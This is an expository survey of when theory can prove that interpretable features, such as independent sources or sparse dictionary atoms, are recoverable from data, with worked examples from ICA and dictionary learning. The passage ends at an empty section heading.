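# Provable guarantees in unsupervised representation learning: what theory can and cannot say about recovering interpretable features from data

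## What does it mean to prove that features can be recovered?

Unsupervised representation learning looks for hidden variables in data without using labels. Given recordings, photographs or sentences, a method returns a simpler description of each one, and researchers hope that the parts of the description correspond to something real, such as a speaker, an object or a topic. Two older methods, independent component analysis (ICA) and dictionary learning, have an extensive mathematical theory. ICA assumes that the hidden variables are statistically independent, while dictionary learning assumes that only a few of them are active in any one data point. In recent years researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that do much the same job as dictionary learning, on the internals of language models. The old mathematical question of when a method provably returns the right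 hidden variables therefore now has a practical use.

### The generative model

Proving that features can be recovered requires a definition of the correct features, which the theory supplies by assuming that hidden variables produced the data. Most of the literature calls these variables latents, and the ICA literature calls them sources. A function g, called the mixing, turns the list of hidden variables z into the data x, so x = g(z). *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates this with pictures. One entry of z might record whether the scene has an elephant in it and another whether it has a pink ball, and g turns this list into pixels. This g is nonlinear, because adding a picture of an elephant to a picture of a ball, pixel by pixel, gives a double exposure rather than a picture of a scene with both.

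In the linear case, g is multiplication by a matrix A, so x = Az. Each latent contributes its column of A to x, scaled by the latent's value. A latent together with its column is a feature.

The world may not really contain such a z. Klindt and colleagues concede that the assumption is controversial and compare it to belief in a Platonic reality behind appearances. Many people prefer the weaker idea that features are things one can extract from data. But even if we accept the whole model and also assume that the mixing is linear, the data still do not determine the latents.

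Different latents and mixing matrices can produce exactly the same data. Suppose the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) mixes two latents, z₁ and z₂, so that the data are x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. The matrix A′ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) produces the same data from the latents z₁′ = z₁ and z₂′ = z₁ + z₂, because A′z′ = (z₁′ + z₂′, z₂′) = (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂).

| Data point x | Latents z, with mixing A | Latents z′, with mixing A′ |
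|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

The left-hand column fits both explanations equally well, and more data would not help. This rival is also one of infinitely many. For any invertible matrix M, Az = (AM⁻¹)(Mz), so each choice of M gives another perfect factorisation. The choice is wider still in the nonlinear case, because any invertible function can take the place of M.

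Every recovery theorem therefore needs an assumption about z or about A, and the theorem's interest depends largely on how believable that assumption is. If the true latents z₁ and z₂ are independent, then z₁′ and z₂′ are correlated (their covariance is the variance of z₁), so assuming independent latents rules out the rival. If the data had instead come from A′ with independent latents, the same assumption would have ruled out A. Sparsity can also separate the two. If the true latents are usually zero, the rival turns the code (3, 0) into (3, 3), so assuming sparse codes gives a reason to prefer A.

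Some alternatives satisfy every assumption of this kind. For example, the matrix with columns (−1, −1) and (4, 2), combined with latents −z₂ and z₁/2, also reproduces the data. It swaps the two features, flips the sign of one and rescales the other, which changes neither their independence nor their sparsity. Reordering, sign change and rescaling are the trivial ambiguities, and linear recovery theorems never remove them. A convention, such as giving every column length one, settles the scale but leaves order and sign open. Few people mind, because if a latent records an object's horizontal position, for instance, there is no fact about whether it should increase to the left or to the right.

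### Three claims of rising strength

"Provable recovery" can refer to quite different achievements, and papers in the field are not always about the same one.

The weakest claim is uniqueness, or identifiability. It assumes unlimited data, so that the probability distribution of x is known exactly. If Az and A′z′ both have that distribution and meet the theorem's assumptions, then A′ must equal A up to the trivial ambiguities. The claim does not include a procedure for finding A. The survey *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), for example, explains the identifiability of linear and nonlinear ICA but contains very little on estimation methods and algorithms.

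A stronger claim adds an algorithm that finds the answer in reasonable time, which usually means time polynomial in the size of the problem. An answer can be unique and still be very hard to find. In dictionary learning, the matrix A is the dictionary, its columns are atoms, and the sparse code of a data point is its list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 atoms and a data point uses 10 of them. Even if the code is unique and the dictionary is known, trying every set of 10 atoms means about 2.6 × 10²³ attempts. Faster methods exist, but finding the best sparse code is NP-hard in general, so a proof that an efficient method works has to rely on some special property of the dictionary or the codes.

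The strongest claim is that the algorithm still works on a finite, noisy sample, with a bound on the error in terms of the amount of data and the level of noise. It is the only one of the three claims that describes the conditions people face in practice. In a sense it also implies the other two, because if a procedure provably returns the true features from data alone, no second set of features meeting the same assumptions could have produced the same data.

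Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, studies how many dimensions a layer needs before a linear readout can recover k active features out of m in the presence of noise. For one fixed set of active features, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability. A guarantee that covers every possible set at once needs a number that grows with the square of k, so it would be badly wrong to quote the first result as a worst-case guarantee. Both results take the feature directions as given, so neither is about learning a dictionary.

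### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

With real data, nobody has the true latents to compare against, but one can train a model twice and check whether the results match. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separately defines two properties that earlier work tended to conflate.

Statistical identifiability means that different training runs of a model agree on the representation they learn. Let r and r′ be the functions from inputs to representations learned by two runs that both reach the minimum of the model's expected loss (the average error over unlimited data). Let H be a group of transformations, chosen in advance, that count as harmless. The model is statistically identifiable up to H, within a tolerance ε, if for every such pair r and r′ there is some h in H with ‖r − h∘r′‖ ≤ ε. The norm is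 the largest difference between r and h∘r′ over the inputs that occur, ignoring a set of probability zero.

The meaning of agreement between two runs depends on H. If H contains only reorderings and sign changes, runs that agree have found the same features. But if H contains every invertible linear map, the same freedom as the matrix M above, two runs can agree without sharing any individual feature.

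Structural identifiability means that the learned representation agrees with the truth. It requires a true latent u(x) behind each data point, and it holds if every minimiser r of the loss satisfies ‖h∘r − u‖ ≤ ε for some h in H. Nelson and colleagues trace this notion to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated a given distribution of observations. Under the textbook definition in statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameters give different distributions, which does not require a true model.

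Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. Suppose both runs match the truth exactly after transformations h and h′ in H, so that h∘r = u and h′∘r′ = u. Then r = h⁻¹∘h′∘r′, so the runs match each other up to a transformation that is also in H. If each run is only within δ of the truth after its transformation, then by the triangle inequality the runs are within 2Cδ of each other, again up to a transformation in H. Here C bounds the factor by which transformations in H can stretch distances. Reorderings and sign changes preserve distances, so for them C = 1 and the bound is 2δ.

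Retraining is therefore a useful test. If two runs remain more than 2δ apart after the best reordering and choice of signs, they cannot both be within δ of the true features. One of them might be, but no one can tell which from the runs alone, and a method that succeeds only on some runs is unreliable.

The converse fails even in ordinary cases. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. Let y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, least squares returns the same wrong line, y = x − 1/6, every time.

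The same thing happens with the mixing matrix A from the table. Principal component analysis, which returns the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, is highly stable, but it does not recover the columns of A. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with equal variance, its leading direction has slope 0.62 and the other has slope −1.62, while the columns of A have slopes 0.5 and 1.

So a failed stability test is more informative than a passed one. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) base their work on run-to-run agreement because it is easy to measure, while the true concepts are unavailable. They call identifiability a "bare minimum" for the high-stakes uses of sparse autoencoders. That seems right, though identifiability alone is not sufficient.

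Even if a method passes every test and has found the latents, it does not follow that a person would recognise them or that a network uses them. Klindt and colleagues treat the interpretability of z as an optional extra assumption, and the theorems hold without it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The third level is recovering the feature's direction up to order, sign and scale. The fifth is showing that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway, which requires an experiment on the network that no recovery theorem can replace.

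### From hidden causes to a network's activations

The theory is relevant to language models because of a conjecture about how networks store information. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation vector. Each number corresponds to a neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than just one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the units of meaning are directions in the space of activations, not single neurons. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adopts a formal version that starts with a chosen list of properties of the input, ρ₁ to ρ_d, such as being written in French. The hypothesis holds for that list if there are directions w₁ to w_d such that the activation vector for an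 input x is approximately ρ₁(x)w₁ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d. The properties may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, since only the step from properties to activations has to be linear.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt and colleagues found a similar pattern in images, where a network's representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball approximates its representation of a picture with both. Ten further examples, a small sample, showed the same effect in the network's representation and no significant effect in the raw pixels. Even if additivity held everywhere, it would not single out one set of directions, for the reason given in the table. Elhage and colleagues point out that this ambiguity exists inside a model, because multiplying the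 word embeddings by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹ leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

The second half of the conjecture is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can contain only m mutually perpendicular directions, so extra features must overlap and interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

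Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case that shows why sparsity helps. They store two on-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% for p = 0.05. The best linear readout explains half of the variance, however sparse the features are.

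Together, the two ideas make finding features in activations look like a dictionary-learning problem. The activation vectors are the data, the feature directions are the atoms, and the sparse code indicates which features are active. Elhage and colleagues described finding the directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, though a dauntingly large one.

They also wanted a solution because a complete list of a model's features would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive. Only with such a list could one argue that certain mechanisms are absent. A list of arbitrary mixtures would not work. For example, someone who monitors z₂′ in the table, believing it to be z₂, will get an alarm whenever z₁ is active.

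Under superposition, knowing the dictionary A may not be enough to determine the code z. In the two-by-two example, anyone who knew A could invert it to find z. With more atoms than dimensions, A has no inverse, and different codes can give the same activations. In the one-number example, h = 0 whether both features are on or both are off. A recovery theorem for such a layer has to show that the dictionary is correct and, separately, that each activation vector has only one sufficiently sparse code in that dictionary.

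## When can independent sources be recovered from a linear mixture?

Two loudspeakers in a room play different pieces of music, and two microphones each record a blend of both. Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover the pieces from the recordings alone. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, uses this example to introduce the basic model x = Az, where x is the recorded signals, z is the sources, and A is the mixing matrix. The model assumes as many sensors as sources, an invertible A, no noise, and independent sources. Every source can be given mean zero and variance one without loss of generality, since no method can recover the scale.

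### Whitening leaves a rotation

The covariance matrix of the data, Σ, is easy to estimate and determines about half of the unknowns in A. For independent sources with variance one, Σ = AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies every data point by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σ, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each variance one. The whitened data are still a mixture of the same sources, now with the matrix Q = Σ^(−1/2)A. Since QQᵀ = Σ^(−1/2)AAᵀΣ^(−1/2) = I, Q is orthogonal, so it only rotates the sources, possibly with a reflection.

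If the matrix A′ from the previous section, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), really did mix two independent sources, then Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q has rows (2, 1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5, which is a rotation by 26.6 degrees. Whitening has reduced four unknown numbers to one angle. With k sources, it reduces k² unknowns to k(k − 1)/2, so for 100 sources, 4,950 of the 10,000 unknowns remain.

The covariance does not determine the missing angle, because whitened data have covariance I for every Q. Whitening happens to undo the mixing for the other matrix of the previous section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), because that matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, but nobody could know this from the data alone.

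### Gaussian sources hide the rotation

If the sources are Gaussian, their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change, so every Q gives the same distribution of data. Factor analysts knew this problem as factor rotation decades before ICA. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* points out that the factors in Gaussian factor analysis are independent too, which makes the name "independent component analysis" a little misleading. ICA differs in assuming that the sources are not Gaussian.

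Now let two independent sources each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. The data points sit at the four corners of a square, so how far the square has been rotated is visible in the data. After a 45-degree rotation, the corners lie at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The two coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero.

Let z₁, …, z_k be independent sources, and let L₁ = a₁z₁ + … + a_kz_k and L₂ = b₁z₁ + … + b_kz_k be two weighted sums of them. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved in the early 1950s that if L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every z_j with a_j and b_j both nonzero is Gaussian. By this result, known as the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two sums that share a non-Gaussian source must be dependent.

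For two sources the proof is short. The characteristic function of a variable z is the average of exp(isz) as a function of s, and it determines the distribution. Let f₁ and f₂ be the logarithms of the characteristic functions of z₁ and z₂ near s = 0. Logarithms of this kind add up for independent variables, so the pair (L₁, L₂) has f₁(a₁s + b₁t) + f₂(a₂s + b₂t). If L₁ and L₂ are independent, this must equal a function of s plus a function of t. Differentiating once in s and once in t then gives

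a₁b₁f₁″(a₁s + b₁t) + a₂b₂f₂″(a₂s + b₂t) = 0.

Each argument can vary while the other stays fixed, because otherwise L₁ and L₂ would be multiples of each other and could not be independent. Both second derivatives are therefore constant, so f₁ and f₂ are quadratic, which is possible only for Gaussian variables. With more sources, or when the f's may not be differentiable, taking repeated differences instead shows that each f is a polynomial, and a theorem of Marcinkiewicz rules out every degree above two. Forré proves a more general result along these lines.

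### Comon's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives conditions under which independent sources can be recovered from a linear mixture. Suppose x = Az, where A is invertible and the sources, the entries of z, are independent and non-constant, with at most one of them Gaussian. If x = Bz′ as well, with B invertible and the entries of z′ independent and non-constant, then B equals A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. The result does not require assuming that at most one entry of z′ is Gaussian.

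This follows from applying Darmois–Skitovich to z′ = Cz, where C = B⁻¹A. If the column of C for z_j had two nonzero entries, two of the independent entries of z′ would both contain z_j, so z_j would have to be Gaussian. So the column of every non-Gaussian source has exactly one nonzero entry. If all the sources are non-Gaussian, C can only reorder and rescale them.

That leaves the case of one Gaussian source, g. The other k − 1 columns have one nonzero entry each, and these entries lie in different rows because C is invertible. In the one remaining row, only g's column can be nonzero, so the corresponding entry of z′ is a multiple of g. If g also appeared in a second entry of z′, the two entries would be correlated, which contradicts their independence. So g's column also has a single nonzero entry. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*,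 later gave a more direct proof, which uses the fact that variables are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of their log density is diagonal.

The theorem does not hold when two sources are Gaussian, because rotating them within the plane they span leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. But the argument about columns still applies to every non-Gaussian source, however many Gaussian sources there are.

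### Finding the angle with fourth moments

Comon's theorem guarantees only that the answer is unique, which is the weakest of the three claims. Most methods for finding the answer start from the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the directions in which whitened data are least Gaussian are good candidates for the sources.

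Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a variable y is from Gaussian. If y has mean zero and variance one, its excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. This is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable and 3 for a Laplace variable, whose density has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Let κ_j be the excess kurtosis of source j. If w is a vector of length one, the mixture w₁z₁ + … + w_kz_k has excess kurtosis w₁⁴κ₁ + … + w_k⁴κ_k.

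The sources with values ±1 always have z⁴ = 1, so each has excess kurtosis κ = −2, the lowest possible value. Their mixture at angle t, z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t, therefore has excess kurtosis −2(cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t).

| Angle t | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

At 45 degrees, the mixture is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so its average fourth power is 2 and the value is 2 − 3 = −1. The value is furthest from zero only at the true axes. *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) has a similar two-source example, in which the search has only four maximisers, the two sources and their negatives.

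Since the squares of the weights sum to one, the sum of their fourth powers is at most one, and it equals one only if a single weight is nonzero. So the absolute kurtosis of a mixture never exceeds the largest |κ_j|, and it equals that value only at a source. Sources with smaller but nonzero |κ_j| are also local maxima, and no other local maxima exist, so a search that reaches a local maximum has found a source.

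Sparse sources suit this method very well. Forré considers a variable that equals +a or −a with probability p each and 0 otherwise, whose excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p). If the variable is active 1% of the time, its excess kurtosis is 97. But at p = 1/6, when it is active a third of the time, its excess kurtosis is zero even though it is not Gaussian. Two such sources are identifiable by Comon's theorem, but the kurtosis search cannot separate them. Petrochilos and Comon, in *A zero-cumulant random variable and its applications*, note that most ICA algorithms use only statistics up to fourth order, so they treat any source of this kind as Gaussian.

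### Algorithms that come with proofs

Comon's earlier algorithm processes a data matrix in polynomial time, but that doesn't establish how many samples are needed for an accurate answer. In 1996, Frieze, Jerrum and Kannan gave the first well-known analysis of the sample size, for data such as random points in a box that an unknown linear map has slanted and stretched. Whitening turns the slanted box into a rotated cube. A local search then looks for directions with an extreme fourth moment (for a cube, the lowest values lie along its axes), and undoing the whitening gives the edges of the slanted box. According to *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (2013), this line of work gives provably efficient algorithms if A is full-dimensional and every source differs from a Gaussian in its fourth moment.

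Other moments can serve the same purpose. Rademacher (2012) applied the local search to the third moment to find an n-dimensional simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) from uniformly random points inside it, a problem that Frieze, Jerrum and Kannan had left open. Both the number of points and the number of arithmetic operations are polynomial in n.

People often use FastICA, which Hyvarinen and Oja (2000) describe in their tutorial as one of the most efficient practical rules. In its kurtosis version, each step replaces a unit vector w with the average of x(w·x)³ over the whitened data x, minus 3w, and rescales the result to length one. In the coordinates of the true sources, the step turns each w_j into κ_jw_j³ before rescaling. Cubing makes small entries much smaller relative to large ones. With the ±1 sources, a vector that starts 30 degrees from a true axis is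 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.41 after two and about 0.00002 after three. These figures assume exact averages. With a finite sample, the error stops shrinking once it reaches the error in the averages.

Fourth moments also fit into a single object, a table M₄ with four indices. Its entry at p, q, r, s is the average of x_px_qx_rx_s minus the value that this average would have for Gaussian data with the same covariance. Independence gives

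M₄[p, q, r, s] = Σ_j κ_j A_pj A_qj A_rj A_sj,

with one term per source. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012), by Anandkumar and colleagues, puts ICA in this form, so that finding A means splitting a table, or tensor, into simple terms. The FastICA step is one way to do so, because multiplying the whitened table by w three times gives exactly the vector that FastICA computes.

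The covariance matrix is also a sum of one simple term per source, but a matrix has infinitely many such splittings, which is the rotation problem again. With three or more indices, the splitting is usually unique. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal found a sufficient condition for uniqueness based on k-rank. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r columns is linearly independent. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) includes a version for N indices, in which a splitting into F terms is unique if the k-ranks of the N matrices involved sum to at least 2F + N − 1. For M₄ all four matrices are A, apart from scale, so the condition becomes 4 × k-rank(A) ≥ 2F + 3. An invertible A with two or more sources always satisfies it. But any source with κ_j = 0 drops out of the sum, so the condition does not cover that source.

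### Noise, weak signals and heavy tails

Gaussian sensor noise disrupts the whitening step because the data's covariance becomes AAᵀ plus the noise covariance, which can't be subtracted if it is unknown. *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise* (2012), by Arora and colleagues, addresses this case, for which they knew of no earlier algorithm with provable guarantees. If each of the n sources is ±1, the data form a mixture of 2ⁿ overlapping Gaussians with the same unknown covariance, which means over a million Gaussians for n = 20.

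Independent Gaussian noise does not change the fourth-order statistics in M₄, whatever the noise covariance. Multiplying M₄ by any vector u twice gives a matrix ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal with entries κ_j(a_j·u)² and a_j is column j of A. If the κ_j all have the same sign, this matrix can replace the covariance in the whitening step (after a change of sign if they are negative). Whitening then leaves a matrix with perpendicular columns, as in the noiseless case.

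Davies (2004), in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*, showed that the mixing matrix A is identifiable but the noise covariance is only partly so. For example, a ±1 source observed with Gaussian noise gives the same data as a noiseless source that is the sum of a ±1 variable and a Gaussian one. Forré proves that this ambiguity disappears if no source contains an independent Gaussian part. But even if we knew A and the noise covariance perfectly, we could not recover the sources exactly, because we still would not know the noise in each data point.

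Nearly Gaussian sources are identifiable in theory, but recovering them can take a very large number of samples. The estimated kurtosis of a Gaussian variable has a standard error of about √(24/N) with N samples. Reducing that error to the size of a true excess kurtosis of 0.1 takes 2,400 samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 240,000. Searching over many directions requires still more samples.

Very heavy tails are also a problem for the common algorithms. These usually have two phases, which *Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis* (2015) describes as making the data isotropic and then optimising something like a fourth moment. Both phases need finite moments. A Cauchy source has no variance, so data containing one have no covariance matrix to whiten with. The identifiability theorem does not require moments, so it still covers these sources even though the common algorithms do not.

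### What happens when sources depend on each other

Real hidden variables are rarely independent. For example, a text in French is more likely than other texts to mention Paris. Any method that whitens the data and then rotates it produces uncorrelated outputs by construction, so it cannot recover correlated latents exactly, even with unlimited data. If two latents have correlation 0.3, a pair of uncorrelated outputs can still match them with correlation 0.99 each. If the latents have correlation 0.8, the highest match that both outputs can reach is 0.89. Mild correlation may therefore do little harm if the method finds the best pair, but it is not guaranteed to find it.

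Uncorrelated sources can be impossible to recover if they are dependent in other ways, even when each is non-Gaussian. Suppose two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance are multiplied by the same random factor, so that both are loud or quiet together. Each resulting signal is heavy-tailed and the two are uncorrelated, but their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the original pair from a linear mixture alone.

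The theory does not require full independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source does not change the average of another, identifies the mixing for sufficiently general source distributions. It also proves that non-Gaussianity is no longer sufficient by itself under this weaker assumption. In the shared volume knob example, the signals are pairwise mean independent and non-Gaussian, but the rotation cannot be recovered.

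Cardoso pioneered another relaxation, which allows dependence within groups of sources and requires independence only between groups. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) studies models of this type. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the groups are unique as long as none of them splits further into independent parts. This uniqueness identifies the subspace for each group but not the individual sources within it, which may not be enough for someone who wants single interpretable features.

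### More sources than sensors

ICA with more sources than sensors is the version closest to superposition. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Comon's conditions to this case. If all sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns of the mixing matrix A are proportional, the data determine A up to the trivial ambiguities, however many sources there are. Even then, no linear map can recover all the sources, because that would require the columns of A to be linearly independent, and they can't be when sources outnumber sensors.

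When there are more sources than sensors, a single Gaussian source can make the mixing columns impossible to recover. Suppose two sensors record two non-Gaussian sources, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one Gaussian source of variance 1, with column (1, 1). Let the first non-Gaussian source be a ±1 variable plus an independent Gaussian of variance 3, and the second a plain ±1 variable. The Gaussian parts of the data then have a covariance matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). Changing the Gaussian source's column to (2, ½) gives the same matrix if the first source is instead a plain ±1 variable and the second is a ±1 variable plus an independent Gaussian of variance ¾. The two descriptions fit the data equally well but have different third columns.

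That example has only two sensors, and recovery is possible more often in larger systems. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that one Gaussian source does not prevent recovery of a generic mixing matrix (any outside a set of probability zero) if the number of sources is not too large. With ten sensors, 45 sources are within the limit. The Gaussian source does not contribute to M₄, so splitting M₄ gives all the other columns, and the covariance then gives the Gaussian source's column.

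Kruskal's condition is stricter. With ten sensors and every ten columns linearly independent, it guarantees a unique splitting of M₄ for up to 18 sources. Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem has no such limit because it uses the whole distribution of the data, while M₄ is a table of fixed size. Even a unique splitting may be hard to compute, because whitening cannot make the columns perpendicular when there are more sources than sensors.

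Even when A is known exactly, the sources remain uncertain, as in the one-number example of superposition, but knowing how often each source is active helps. Suppose three independent on-off sources feed two sensors, with x₁ = z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₂ + z₃. The columns of A, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are identifiable, but the data point (1, 1) occurs either when only z₁ and z₂ are on or when only z₃ is on. If each source is on 5% of the time, the second explanation is 19 times as likely as the first, so choosing it is sensible but will be wrong, on average, for one in twenty such data points.

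## When is a sparse dictionary the only one that fits the data?

In the three-source example at the end of the previous section, the data point (1, 1) had two explanations, and only the sources' probabilities made one more likely than the other. If no data point used more than one source, (1, 1) could come only from z₃. Dictionary learning makes a similar assumption, that each code has at most k nonzero entries. These entries need not be independent, so a feature for French text can be correlated with a feature for mentions of Paris. The theorems below are only about uniqueness and ignore how much computation it takes to find the dictionary.

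### Sparse codes in a known dictionary

Let A be a dictionary whose columns are its atoms. Two different codes z and z′ give the same data point when A(z − z′) = 0, which means that the columns where they differ are linearly dependent. The spark of A is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, which is one more than the k-rank in Kruskal's condition. If z and z′ each have at most k nonzero entries, they differ in at most 2k places. A k-sparse code is therefore unique if k is less than half the spark, a rule given by Donoho and Elad (2003) in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The rule cannot be improved without further assumptions. If some 2k or fewer columns are dependent, the terms of c₁a₁ + … + c_sa_s = 0 can be split between the two sides, with at most k on each, which gives two k-sparse codes for one point.

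The unit vectors a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2) lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. No two are parallel, but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3. Codes with one nonzero entry are unique, but codes with two are not, because any two of the atoms can produce every point in the plane. For example, 2a₁ + a₂ = a₁ − a₃ = −a₂ − 2a₃. Only the first of these codes has no negative entries, so requiring nonnegative coefficients would remove the ambiguity in this case. The spark rule doesn't account for signs, so it can be too strict for sparse autoencoders, whose codes usually have no negative entries.

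Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out that deciding whether the spark exceeds 2k is NP-hard. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity μ between two atoms, can be computed by comparing all pairs, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose s unit-length atoms satisfy c₁a₁ + … + c_sa_s = 0 with nonzero coefficients, numbered so that c₁ is the largest in absolute value. Taking the inner product with a₁ gives |c₁| ≤ (s − 1)μ|c₁|, so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes are therefore unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. In the three-vector example, μ = 1/2, so the lower bound on the spark is 3, which equals the spark.

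In larger dictionaries the bound can be very loose. Any 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.03, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most 17 active atoms. But almost every dictionary of that size has spark 1,001, which makes codes with up to 500 active atoms unique.

Uniqueness in this sense gives no protection against noise. Two atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, but their endpoints are only 0.017 apart, so a small error is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) deals with this. A dictionary has the RIP at sparsity s with constant δ < 1 if

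(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every s-sparse z. The difference of two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so the property at sparsity 2k makes k-sparse codes unique. It also limits the damage from noise: if two k-sparse codes both reproduce a data point to within η, they differ by at most 2η/√(1 − δ). The three vectors have δ = 1/2 at sparsity 2, so two 1-sparse codes can differ by at most 2.83η. At sparsity 3 they fail, because A sends (1, 1, 1) to zero. Low coherence can provide similar protection, as Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed.

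### Atoms lie where subspaces meet

Now suppose A is unknown. Could a different dictionary B, also with m atoms, give k-sparse codes for the same data? If k = 1, every data point is a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on m lines through the origin. One nonzero point on each line determines the atoms up to order, sign and scale.

If k = 2, each data point lies on a plane spanned by two atoms. A single point no longer gives the direction of an atom, but the intersection of two planes can. For example, the plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃ along the line through a₁. For general k, each support has its own k-dimensional subspace, and intersecting enough of these subspaces leaves the line through a single atom. A uniqueness proof can therefore first show that any other dictionary that fits the data has the same subspaces, and then intersect them. The first step requires so much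 data because any k points lie on some subspace of at most k dimensions, so finding k points on a subspace is no evidence that it belongs to a support.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a uniqueness theorem that requires k + 1 data points on the subspace of every possible support, with 2k less than the spark. It also requires that k + 1 data points share a k-dimensional subspace only if they have the same support, so any such group identifies a true subspace. Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that this condition "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". The theorem also rules out only other dictionaries that meet similar conditions, which leaves open whether a less regular dictionary fits the data too.

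Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the rival dictionary. They put k·C(m, k) data points on each true subspace, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Any k of these points are linearly independent. The rival has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k of the points on each true subspace must share one. Those k points span the true subspace. They also lie in the rival's subspace for that support, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are the same.

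Their example of the intersection step has three atoms and k = 2. Suppose the true planes of the pairs 12, 13 and 23 are the rival dictionary's planes 23, 12 and 13, respectively. The true planes 12 and 13 meet along a₁, and the corresponding rival planes, 23 and 12, meet along b₂, so a₁ and b₂ are parallel. In the same way, a₂ is parallel to b₃ and a₃ to b₁, so the rival is only a reordered and rescaled copy of the true dictionary.

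This argument needs k·C(m, k)² points in total because it uses one fixed set of codes for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. For a given dictionary and randomly drawn coefficients, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 points per support are enough with probability one. The 2006 theorem uses the same number per support but also places conditions on the rival, which this result does not need.

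A correct dictionary may not look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that applied sparse coding to 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images after a random matrix had compressed each patch to half as many measurements. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches produced the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images.

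### Atoms that always appear together

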